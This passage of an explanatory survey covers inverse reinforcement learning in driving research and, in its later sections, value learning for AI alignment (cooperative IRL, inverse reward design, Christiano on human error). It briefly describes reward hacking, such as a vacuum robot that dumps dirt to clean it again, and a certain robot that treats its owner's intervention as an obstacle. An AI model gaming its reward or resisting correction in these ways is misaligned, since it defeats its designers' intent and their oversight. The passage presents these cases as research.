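| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn Boltzmann, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL did best. The differences between models were statistically significant, but small among the best models. The turn-by-turn model already achieved most of the improvement over the fastest route, so learning what taxi drivers trade off mattered more than finding the best way to resolve the ambiguity. Maximum entropy IRL had a clearer advantage in how much probability it assigned to the routes drivers actually took.

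In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same team added time of day, accidents, congestion and road closures, and gave every road segment its own feature. The average match rose to 82.6% of the distance, and 61.0% of trips matched at least 90%. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new information, because the model also trained on 80% of the trips this time instead of 20%.

That paper also contains a good test of inferring rewards against copying behaviour. The copying models predicted a driver's next turn from what drivers had done at the same intersection. Without any information about the destination, such a model was right 85.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell as the researchers specified the destination more precisely, reaching 59.3% with the map divided into four million cells, because few recorded trips passed the same intersection on the way to the same cell. The IRL model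 used the exact destination and got 91.0% of turns right, or 93.2% with the traffic and time-of-day features. Drivers still care about the same things when they head for a new address, so every earlier trip helps to predict the new one.

Ziebart and colleagues scaled the weights so that a mile of interstate counts as about 55 seconds, the time it takes to drive it at 65 miles per hour. The weights for turns and smaller roads can therefore be read in seconds too. Every segment also adds a fixed 1.4 seconds, which penalises routes made up of many short streets.

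These weights are less informative about what the drivers cared about. The drivers rated the influences on their route choices out of 5, with accidents at 4.50, sporting events at 4.27 and weather at 3.62. The model had a feature for accidents but none for sporting events or weather. If drivers avoid the streets around a stadium on game nights, the features for individual segments can slightly raise the average penalty on those streets, but the model will still penalize them too much on quiet nights and too little during a game. Likewise, Ziebart and colleagues write that the model can learn to imitate a driver's avoidance of stressful routes without representing stress. That is fine for recommending a route, but the weight on a road then combines the driver's different reasons for taking or avoiding it.

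A year later, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues tried the method outside driving, on diaries in which 12,248 Americans recorded how they spent a day. They measured how many bits each model needed to encode a day's sequence of activities, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. A simple Markov model, which predicts each activity from the one before, needed 122.6 bits, and IRL needed 118.3. The IRL model also used the person's age and sex and the time of day, so even this 4% improvement may not come from inferring a reward.

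The days recorded in activity diaries are harder to model than drives, partly because people choose how long to spend on each activity. A driver's time on a road segment depends largely on traffic, so the taxi model could treat expected time as a cost and focus on the sequence of turns. A standard Markov model represents duration badly because it assumes that the chance of stopping is the same at every moment, whereas people brush their teeth for about a minute and a half and then stop.

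### Parking lots and highway driving styles

The taxi study treated a car as a point moving along a map. An automated car also has to decide how to steer, brake and accelerate, and engineers normally tune the penalties on these movements by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov, Ng and Thrun (2008) used demonstrations to tune these penalties for a robotic car.

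The car's planner already had a cost function with a handful of terms, including the distance driven forwards and in reverse, closeness to obstacles and departures from the marked lanes. Nobody knew how to weigh these terms, for example how many metres of detour to accept to avoid backing up. Instead of setting the weights by hand, the researchers had a driver demonstrate several styles, keeping to the lanes in one, cutting across the lot in another, and reversing in a third when this made the trip shorter. They adapted the feature-matching idea of 2004 to find weights for each style, and the planner then produced paths recognisably similar to the driver's.

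The driver again adopted the styles on purpose, which makes them easier to tell apart than the habits of ordinary drivers. The planner already included a model of how a car moves and the locations of the obstacles, so the demonstrations had to supply only a few trade-offs between goals. A few trajectories can be enough for that.

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard proposed that owners teach a car their preferred driving style by driving it for a while. Some passengers like brisk acceleration and others prefer a gentle ride, but most would struggle to tune a planner's settings to their taste. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each driver, using recordings of that driver on the highway.

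The cost function was built from hand-designed features, including acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), speed, position in the lane and following distance. Each feature is added up over a stretch of driving, so two seconds of hard braking add more to the total cost than one second does. The model is again maximum entropy IRL, in which a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its total cost rises.

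A car on a highway can follow infinitely many slightly different curves, however, so the segment-by-segment calculation for road maps no longer works. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard therefore replaced the average over all trajectories with the features of the single most likely one:

E_w[f(τ)] ≈ f(τ*), where τ* is the trajectory with the highest w·f(τ)

To learn the weights, the computer finds the best trajectory under the current weights, starting from the situation the driver was in, and compares that trajectory's features with those of the driver's trajectory. If the planned trajectory has more acceleration than the driver's, the computer increases the penalty on acceleration and plans again.

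The approximation would fail badly with the three routes from the earlier example. As long as minutes cost anything at all, the most likely route is the 10-minute one, so its features never match an average of 11 minutes. Steering and braking are more forgiving, because the best trajectory usually shifts a little when the weights do. Suppose a driver has to gain 5 metres per second to reach the desired speed. Let discomfort be the square of the acceleration a, added up over time, and let every second below the desired speed also have a cost. Speeding up takes 5/a seconds, so the total is

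cost = w(comfort)·5a + w(time)·5/a

which is lowest when a = √(w(time)/w(comfort)). A driver who accelerates at 1 metre per second squared is giving the two features equal weight. One who accelerates twice as hard is weighting time four times as heavily as comfort.

The best trajectory depends only on the ratio of the weights, not on their size. In the full model, the size of the weights expresses how consistent a driver is, so the single-trajectory approximation cannot measure that consistency. The approximation also partly returns to the assumption that caused trouble with noisy drivers, because it treats the demonstrations as attempts at one best trajectory. Errors that average out do little harm, but if a driver habitually brakes late through inattention, the algorithm will infer that the driver likes hard braking.

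Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard reported that the learned cost functions could reproduce different driving styles from real drivers' data. Because every driver's style is described with the same features, an analyst can compare drivers by comparing their weights. But hard acceleration usually comes with high jerk, so two quite different pairs of weights on these features can fit the same driver about equally well. A short stretch of ordinary highway driving is also unlikely to include a near-collision, so it provides little evidence about how the driver would trade comfort against safety in one. Finally, the work was meant to make passengers comfortable, and people may not want to be driven the way they drive.

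### Route preferences in Google Maps

Route learning has since grown far beyond one city's taxis. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) used a road network with 200 million states. The demonstrations were 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, made over two weeks by users with navigation switched on. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over a large cluster.

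At this scale, computing the expectation in Ziebart and colleagues' method becomes the main obstacle. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with separate reward models and merged road segments where the driver had no choice. They also shortened the calculation by considering all possible routes for the first few steps and then assuming the driver takes the single best route. Their algorithm is equivalent to maximum margin planning if there are no initial steps and to maximum entropy IRL if they are unlimited. With ten steps, it produced the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues hypothesize that this may be closer to how people choose, weighing nearby options carefully and distant ones roughly.

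Inferring a reward was also more practical than building a table of policies, which would need an entry for every combination of road segment and destination. A reward needs only one value for each turn, which Google can compute in advance and use in a fast search algorithm when somebody asks for directions.

The baseline was the fastest route after engineers had added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Across the world, the routes it recommended for drivers matched the route taken exactly on 42.8% of trips, and the IRL model's did on 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9% by the paper's calculation. For mopeds and other two-wheelers the relative gain was 24.1%, but the data for those came only from a set of test cities. Results for cars in the nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

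| Reward | Exact route matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned linear weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per road segment | 50.3% |

The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference. With the largest reward model, maximum entropy IRL reached 50.1%. Just over half of the gain over the hand-tuned baseline came from the last row, where each road segment gets its own parameter. These parameters don't explain why people use a road. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a street as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers went through anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road. The reward is useful for navigation because it corrects the map's error, but it doesn't reflect a preference for driving through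 gates.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences, and they attribute this to the quality of the demonstrated routes. Another complication is that these users were navigating with the app, so some of their routes probably reflect what the app had already computed and suggested instead of the users' own preferences.

Later work has moved towards rewards that vary with context and towards modelling individual drivers. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Zhao and Liang that learns a context-dependent route reward. The 2026 paper criticises most learning-based methods for predicting the spread of routes between two places, or inferring a hidden reward, without trying to recover how undesirable a particular driver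 finds each road. Barnes and colleagues also name personalisation as a possible next step, since their rewards vary by region but not by person.

All these studies recovered trade-offs among comfort, time and distance, using features that engineers had chosen in advance. The studies with the fewest features give the most readable results, such as how many extra seconds of travel drivers would accept to avoid a left turn. The best predictions come from models with millions of parameters, which nobody can read as a list of preferences. The rewards learned from highway driving represent other drivers only as cars at a certain distance, and don't measure how a manoeuvre affects the people inside them.

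## 2016–2026: cars that infer how drivers treat one another

In dense traffic, a merging driver often gets a gap only because another driver makes one. A reward that represents the car in the next lane as a distance to maintain can't explain why its driver slows down to make room. From 2016, researchers used IRL to predict how other drivers would respond to a car, and then tried to measure how much weight one driver gives another's interests.

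### Planning around another driver's response

Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other cars will go and kept out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that this makes autonomous cars defensive and hard for people to understand, because it ignores how people react to the car. A planner that can predict those reactions can use them when choosing the car's actions.

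Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis, describes the method in detail. The researchers recorded driving in a simulator and used IRL to find a linear reward that explained it. They could then have treated the car and the person as players in a game, each unsure what the other wants. Sadigh rejects this because the computation is intractable and because people don't solve games in everyday tasks. The thesis instead assumes that, over a few moments, the person can tell what the car is about to do and responds in the best way available:

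u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here u_R and u_H are the steering and acceleration of the car and the person, and R_R and R_H are their rewards over the planning period. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again.

To improve a plan, the computer has to know how the person's best response changes when the plan changes slightly. At the best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must stay zero as the plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

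∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the car takes u metres out of the gap in front of a person, who drops back by h metres. The person dislikes both dropping back and losing clearance, so let R_H = −h² − (u − h)². The second derivative with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives ½, meaning the person drops back half a metre for every metre the car takes.

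In the user study, ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the car had a reward similar to the one learned from people, which favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term that rewarded or penalised some effect on the person. When the term penalised the person's speed, the car moved in front of the person, who braked. When it rewarded the car for getting the person further to the left or right, the car blocked two lanes and the person moved into the third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, and more people went first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, and all three effects were statistically significant.

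The study shows that the car could influence people in the intended direction. It is weaker evidence that the inferred weights were right, since almost anyone who dislikes collisions will brake when a car cuts in. People also didn't respond exactly as the model predicted. Sadigh lists further limits: the simulator was simple, and the method handled only one human driver at a time and used the same weights for everyone.

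In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues relaxed the last of these by estimating a driver's style or attentiveness during the encounter. Their car can also probe, such as by inching forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver lets it through. They report that probing significantly outperformed passive observation. Probing lets the car create a situation that distinguishes between two explanations of a driver's behaviour, instead of waiting for one to occur, but the other driver then has to deal with that situation.

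In these experiments, the car used the person's reward only to predict how the person would respond. The car's own reward, R_R, did not count what the person lost by braking. An accurate model of what someone wants can therefore help a machine get in that person's way. Whether the machine's reward should include the person's interests is a separate design decision.

### Courtesy as a cost

One way to make that decision is to subtract the person's loss, multiplied by a weight λ, from the car's gain. In the example above, a person who responds to the car as well as possible still loses u²/2. If the car gains 2 units for every metre it takes, it maximises 2u − λu²/2 by taking u = 2/λ metres when λ is positive. It takes as much as it can when λ = 0, two metres when λ = 1, and one metre when λ = 2.

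IRL would run this calculation backwards. If a human driver in the same position takes one metre, the inferred λ is 2. But she may have stopped at one metre because she was afraid of damaging her own bumper. Unless the model includes that fear in her own reward, the analysis will attribute her stopping there to courtesy.

In *Courteous autonomous cars* (2018), Sun, Zhan, Tomizuka and Dragan proposed a courteous cost for driving. Wu, Sun and colleagues describe it as a cost learned through IRL so that cars interact with people in a more humanlike way (*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, 2020).

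Wu and colleagues' study shows how a reward usually accounts for interaction when it has no separate term for courtesy. They used 233 pairs of real trajectories from a roundabout, each pairing a car trying to enter with one already inside. Of their six features, four described the driver's own speed, acceleration and jerk. The other two measured how close the cars would come within the next second and how similar their distances to the point of conflict would be, so the features can't distinguish courtesy from caution.

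More courtesy is also not always better for everyone. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five courtesy strategies in a traffic simulator, using hand-written rules instead of IRL. Courteous vehicles could benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. But in moderate and heavy traffic, at the same level of courtesy, the altruism strategy was safer than the egoism strategy, while egoism moved traffic better and scored higher on fairness. Choosing between them still requires someone to decide how much safety, traffic flow and fairness each matter.

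### An angle for selfishness

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how a person weighs rewards to themselves against rewards to someone else, and they write it as an angle φ. The utility of driver 1 is

g₁ = cos(φ₁)·r₁ + sin(φ₁)·r₂

where r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's. A driver at 0° is egoistic and ignores the other's reward. At 45° the two rewards count equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90° only the other's reward counts. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains utility from the other's loss. The earlier studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite classify about half of people as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic, another word for egoistic.

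Suppose yielding costs a driver 1 unit of reward and gives the merging driver 2. The driver yields if

−cos(φ) + 2·sin(φ) > 0

This means tan(φ) must exceed ½, so φ must exceed about 27°. An egoistic driver keeps going and a prosocial one yields. An observer can narrow the range for φ by watching several encounters. If a driver yields in this case but refuses when the merging driver would gain only 1, for which the threshold is 45°, then φ lies between about 27° and 45°.

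The calculation needs both drivers' rewards on a common scale. Suppose the merging driver is visibly in a hurry and gains 4 rather than 2. The threshold falls from 27° to 14°, so a driver at 20° yields. An observer who assumes a gain of 2 will wrongly conclude that this driver's angle is above 27°. To infer from choices how much a driver cares about someone else, the analyst must first settle how much that other person stands to gain.

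Schwarting and colleagues obtained the rewards and the angle separately. They used maximum entropy IRL to learn the reward functions from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories recorded on US Highway 101. They then estimated φ during each encounter, in three steps:

1. Take a range of candidate angles and compute the trajectory that each one predicts.
2. Compare the predicted trajectories with what the driver actually did.
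3. Give each angle a likelihood that falls with the distance between the two, following a bell curve.

For example, suppose an angle of 0° predicts that a car will move 10 metres, 45° predicts 4 metres, and the car moves 5 metres. If the two angles were equally likely beforehand and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the probability of 45° rises to about 79%. Schwarting and colleagues also derived a second likelihood, based on how far the observed trajectory falls short of the best one for each angle.

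The predicted trajectories come from a game in which the drivers choose simultaneously. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver can do better by changing only their own. Sadigh had rejected this kind of model as unrealistic. Schwarting and colleagues accept that drivers don't explicitly compute their plans, but think the equilibrium captures the back-and-forth of a merge, where it is often unclear who leads and who follows. They treat safety requirements as constraints on the plans, not as part of the reward.

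They tested the predictions on 92 merges and reported the mean squared error in position, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes:

| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.0 |
| Game, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game, angle re-estimated during the encounter | 0.753 |

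The paper's headline 25% reduction in error compares the last row with the first, and part of that reduction comes from modelling interaction at all. Estimating the angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the egoistic game. Because the errors are squared, the 25% reduction corresponds to only about 13% in the typical error in metres.

The improvement still seems real, but it may not come from modeling altruism. Any parameter that the computer keeps adjusting to fit a driver's latest movements is likely to help predict the next ones. None of the four models has an adjustable parameter without a moral meaning, such as preferred following distance, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement depends on the social interpretation of φ.

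In one of the merges, both drivers appear egoistic after two seconds, and the driver in the main lane leaves too small a gap for the other car. At five seconds this driver drops back, and the estimate for them becomes more prosocial. Once the other car has merged, the driver closes up again and the estimate returns to egoistic. A person's general concern for others presumably doesn't change that quickly. The driver may have noticed the merging car late or decided that yielding was safer than being hit.

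Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, a statistically significant difference. But the same person merges at one junction and lets others in at the next, so the angle probably reflects both character and circumstances. It can be measured only while the cars affect each other. In a simulated merge where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was poor before the interaction, converged during it and drifted away afterwards.

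None of this is a serious problem for predicting a merge. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the autonomous car waited while two egoistic drivers passed and then turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down. But the designer also has to choose the car's own angle, and observing drivers can only show which angles are common. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also that the user could choose the setting, or that the car could become more competitive when merging.

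### Where IRL stands beside other methods

*Driving with Style* (2019) reported that rewards learned with maximum entropy IRL gave a general-purpose planner a better driving style than manual tuning by experts. Wu and colleagues reported that their method predicted more accurately and converged faster than two earlier IRL methods. But an engineer who wants a car to drive well can also use imitation learning, or ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward from another source.

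The reward can now come from several sources. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites CaRL, which trains planning policies with simple rewards, and AutoReward, which uses large language models to design rewards. It also cites DriveReward, a 2026 dataset and reward model that combines vision and language. Gen-Drive starts with a generative driving policy and fine-tunes it using a reward model and reinforcement learning. The survey also cites an IRL study of how autonomous vehicles change the way people follow the car ahead.

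This suggests that IRL has a fairly specialised role in driving today. It is one of several sources of rewards, and its clearest uses are predicting what people will do, tuning a planner to drive like them, and choosing routes, as Google Maps does. The boundary between IRL and imitation learning is also loose. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later summary of Sadigh's research programme, presents its models of human drivers as imitation learning.

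### Why driving suits the method

Driving has several features that make IRL easier, and the studies depend on them to different degrees. One is that cars obey known physics. Wu and colleagues assume that all vehicles share the same known dynamics, and Sadigh treats the outcome of each action as certain, which is reasonable over short periods. The analyst can therefore attribute whatever physics doesn't explain about a car's motion to the driver's choices. This works best on an empty road. In a merge, the outcome of braking or accelerating also depends on another person, and Sadigh and Schwarting needed different theories of human interaction to account for that person's behavior.

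Short lists of features also work well. Wu and colleagues used six, and Abbeel and Ng used fifteen on their simulated highway. But a short list may work because a parameter added later accounts for what the list omits. In Google's route model, the separate parameter for each road segment did this, and φ may do it for merges.

Driving's most obvious advantage over most other activities is that competent demonstrators are easy to find and can be recorded without their help. However, pooling them can hide how they differ. Wu and colleagues assume that drivers keep roughly the same reward throughout a recording and don't model differences between people, so they describe their result as an average. If half the drivers always yield and half never do, an average reward may not describe any of them.

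The effects of a driving decision also appear quickly. Schwarting and colleagues could watch a refusal, a concession and the gap closing in a single short merge. Fast feedback lets an analyst link an act to its result, and a planner can work while looking only a short way ahead, though Sadigh notes that a car on real roads would need a longer horizon.

The most important condition may be that hard safety rules can stay outside the learned reward. Schwarting and colleagues impose them as constraints. Wu and colleagues compare what the driver did only with collision-free trajectories, reasoning that drivers already treat safety as a requirement. This is sensible engineering because a small error in a weight then can't make a crash look worthwhile. It also means that the learned reward never has to specify how bad a crash is, or for whom. Sadigh's planner handled collisions through the reward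 and, according to the thesis, needed more emphasis on safety before it could go on the road.

### What drivers do and what they endorse

People may not want a car to drive the way they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. At a later session, each student rode as a passenger in four simulated cars. One reproduced the student's own driving, with the telltale jitter smoothed out, though the students were not told this. The other three drove aggressively, defensively, and like another participant, respectively.

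Overall, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style correctly. The style they preferred correlated strongly (0.86) with the one they believed was theirs, which correlated much less (0.40) with their actual style.

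An IRL system trained on these people's driving would have learned a style that many of them didn't want, and asking them whether it drove like them wouldn't have revealed the error. Simply making every car more cautious wouldn't correct this. The difference between own and preferred style was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others, changing lanes around a slowing car, some participants found their own driving too cautious. One complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although it was repeating exactly what they had done.

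The study had only 15 participants, the simulator didn't move, and there were only four driving styles to choose from. Six participants never preferred a style other than their own. Even so, the study is direct evidence that the reward that explains how someone drives can differ from what they prefer when somebody else is driving. Basu and colleagues conclude that a system needs kinds of input besides demonstrations. Sadigh's thesis offers one, in which people say which of two trajectories they prefer.

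Speeding raises the same problem for whole groups of drivers. If a reward includes speed as a feature and the recorded drivers habitually speed, IRL will infer that they value speeding. Wu and colleagues avoid this by defining their speed feature as the squared difference from the speed limit, which treats driving 10 over the limit as the same error as driving 10 under. The choice of feature determines whether speeding counts as a preference or an error, and neither version shows what drivers think the limit should be.

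In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) argued that autonomous cars should follow the crowd. Their car used a reward learned by IRL, minus a penalty for departing from the average behaviour of nearby drivers. The penalty was divided by the variance of those drivers' behaviour, so it was strong only when they behaved alike. For example, the pull towards 70 is 400 times as strong when three nearby cars are travelling at 69, 70 and 71 (a variance of 1) as when they are travelling at 50, 70 and 90 (a variance of 400).

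In simulation, this car swerved around a stalled vehicle that it couldn't detect, because everyone else had. It moved over for an ambulance with no rule about ambulances. It also exceeded the speed limit when everyone else did, and followed three cars off the highway at the wrong exit. The formula treats all four cases alike, whether the drivers' agreement reflects a hazard, a rule, a bad habit or a coincidence.

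In Landolfi and Dragan's user studies, participants preferred a car that goes along with traffic, even after the researchers removed the scenario in which it avoided a collision. This is some evidence that people approve of such a car, but they may still want other drivers to slow down outside their children's school. How people drive depends partly on what everyone else is doing, so it can differ from the rule they would choose for everyone.

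### Choices between harms

Much of the debate about the ethics of autonomous cars concerns crash dilemmas, in which a car can avoid harming one person only by harming another. Driving data contain almost no evidence about how people would want these resolved, because few drivers ever face such a choice, and those who do may have too little time to act on a considered preference.

Maximum entropy IRL updates each feature's weight using the difference between the feature's expected and observed values. Suppose an analyst adds one feature for harm to a pedestrian and another for harm to a passenger. If all the alternatives are collision-free, as in Wu and colleagues' method, both features are always zero, so the difference is zero and the data can't change the weights. If the alternatives do include crashes, the recordings show drivers avoiding both kinds of harm, and both weights become strongly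 negative. Learning how bad one harm is compared with the other would still require choices that the recordings don't contain.

Researchers have therefore asked people directly. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put participants in a series of dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves for others. Participants also considered the victims' ages and would swerve onto a sidewalk if that saved more lives.

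In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants weighed a risk to the driver against a risk to pedestrians. As the driver's risk rose, the pedestrians' risk also had to be higher for participants to favour the pedestrians, but it did not have to rise by as much. On average, participants would protect the pedestrians even when the pedestrians' risk was somewhat lower than the driver's.

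An analyst could fit a reward to such survey answers with the same logit model that IRL uses. But the answers are judgements about imagined cases, and people who choose to sacrifice themselves in a survey risk nothing. The answers may be better evidence of what people endorse than of what they would do, which could be an advantage for a moral question.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the debate about the ethics of these vehicles should extend to ordinary traffic, where every manoeuvre redistributes risk among road users. In their representative survey in Germany, participants' preferences for how a car should drive differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and participants were willing to accept risk themselves to benefit others.

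A driver overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road has to divide the spare width between the cyclist and the oncoming traffic. With the right features, IRL could use driving data to estimate the rate at which drivers trade one person's clearance for another's. Researchers could then compare that rate with the one people choose in a survey. If the two differed greatly, the designer would have to decide which one the car should follow.

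## 2015–2019: the proposal to align AI by learning values, and the problem of human error

In the driving studies, an engineer still decided the machine's purpose. Russell and his colleagues made a more ambitious proposal for AI in general, in which a machine's only objective would be to satisfy a person's preferences as fully as possible. The machine would start out not knowing those preferences and would use the person's behaviour as evidence of them.

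*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure we gave it the right purpose. People are bad at stating purposes. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

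Uncertainty about the reward gives a machine a reason to be careful. Suppose a household robot could throw out a pile of old papers. It assigns a 90% chance to the owner being glad of the space, worth +1, and a 10% chance to the papers being important, worth −20. Throwing them out has an expected reward of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so leaving them alone is better. If the bother of being asked is worth −0.1 to the owner, asking first is better still, at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The robot can also learn about the reward if the owner grabs the papers back. A robot that was certain the owner wanted the space would gain nothing by asking and would treat the owner's intervention only as an obstacle.

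In this form of the proposal, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want to "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", so nobody has to write down human values correctly in advance.

They identify two reasons why ordinary IRL falls short of this. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning may infer a desire for coffee and adopt it as its own, when it should be helping the person get coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that IRL assumes the person is getting on with a task and ignoring the robot. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. The robot would learn more if the person pointed out where the spare beans are and it could ask what the steam button does.

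### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At the start, chance draws a state and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward:

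R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot. Each player then sees what the other did. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the robot knows more about θ. Teaching and asking questions can therefore be good moves, even without a separate reward for them.

Games in which cooperating players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player's plan has to allow for everything the other may have observed. In this game, however, the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the two-player game to a planning problem for a single coordinator. The coordinator sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible value of θ.

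The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. It has one state for each combination of world state and possible value of θ, so 100 world states and 10 possible reward functions give 1,000 states. Because the problem is a POMDP, the players can do as well as possible with policies that depend only on the present world state and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

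POMDPs are still hard to solve. The reduction also assumes that the human and the robot have agreed on a joint strategy beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible in reality, though they suggest it may help train people to be better teachers.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

In their main example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Since the robot learns nothing more about θ after watching, its best choice is the one with the highest reward at its average estimate of θ.

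A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, valuing two staples at 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each item at 1. If they ignore the robot, they make two staples. A robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely then infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which the person values at 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that θ is 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 in the demonstration and gained 4.1 afterwards.

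Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips leads to 92θ, and making one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach.

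They tested this in a simulated grid where some areas have higher rewards than others. A simulated human first moved a robot around while the learning algorithm, maximum entropy IRL, observed. The robot then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. It chose its path to maximise

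φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path τ. The second penalizes the difference between the path's features and those the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much teaching matters. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations led to significantly better results on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost because its estimate was wrong.

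The robot wrongly assumed that it was watching an approximate expert, yet it still learned more from the teacher. But the teacher was a program that had the robot's algorithm and the exact reward. The experiment shows the advantage of good teaching, but does not show whether ordinary people would teach this way.

Hadfield-Menell and several of the same colleagues extended the idea to engineers in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by treating the reward function an engineer writes, or proxy, as evidence about the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers tend to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose an engineer tunes a parking robot on dry asphalt and gives ice no weight. Any weight on ice would have produced the same behaviour there, so the proxy is no evidence that ice is harmless. The robot remains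 uncertain about ice and plans to avoid it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach reduced reward hacking, in which a machine scores well on the written reward in ways its designer didn't intend.

### The easy problem that is still hard

All of these methods need a model of human behaviour. In the cooperative game, the human knows θ and acts sensibly given it. In inverse reward design, the engineer notices when a proxy produces bad behaviour. But real people misjudge, forget and give in to temptation.

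Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, argued that human error is the central difficulty, though he called learning values a particularly promising angle on AI safety. To isolate the difficulty, he imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered even this simplified problem wide open.

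More data can't help, because the table already contains all of it. With a perfect model of the person's behaviour, a machine could imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. "The error model isn't an afterthought," Christiano writes, "it's the main affair." For example, if a driver habitually brakes late, we could predict every braking point to the metre and still not know whether a car should brake late on her behalf.

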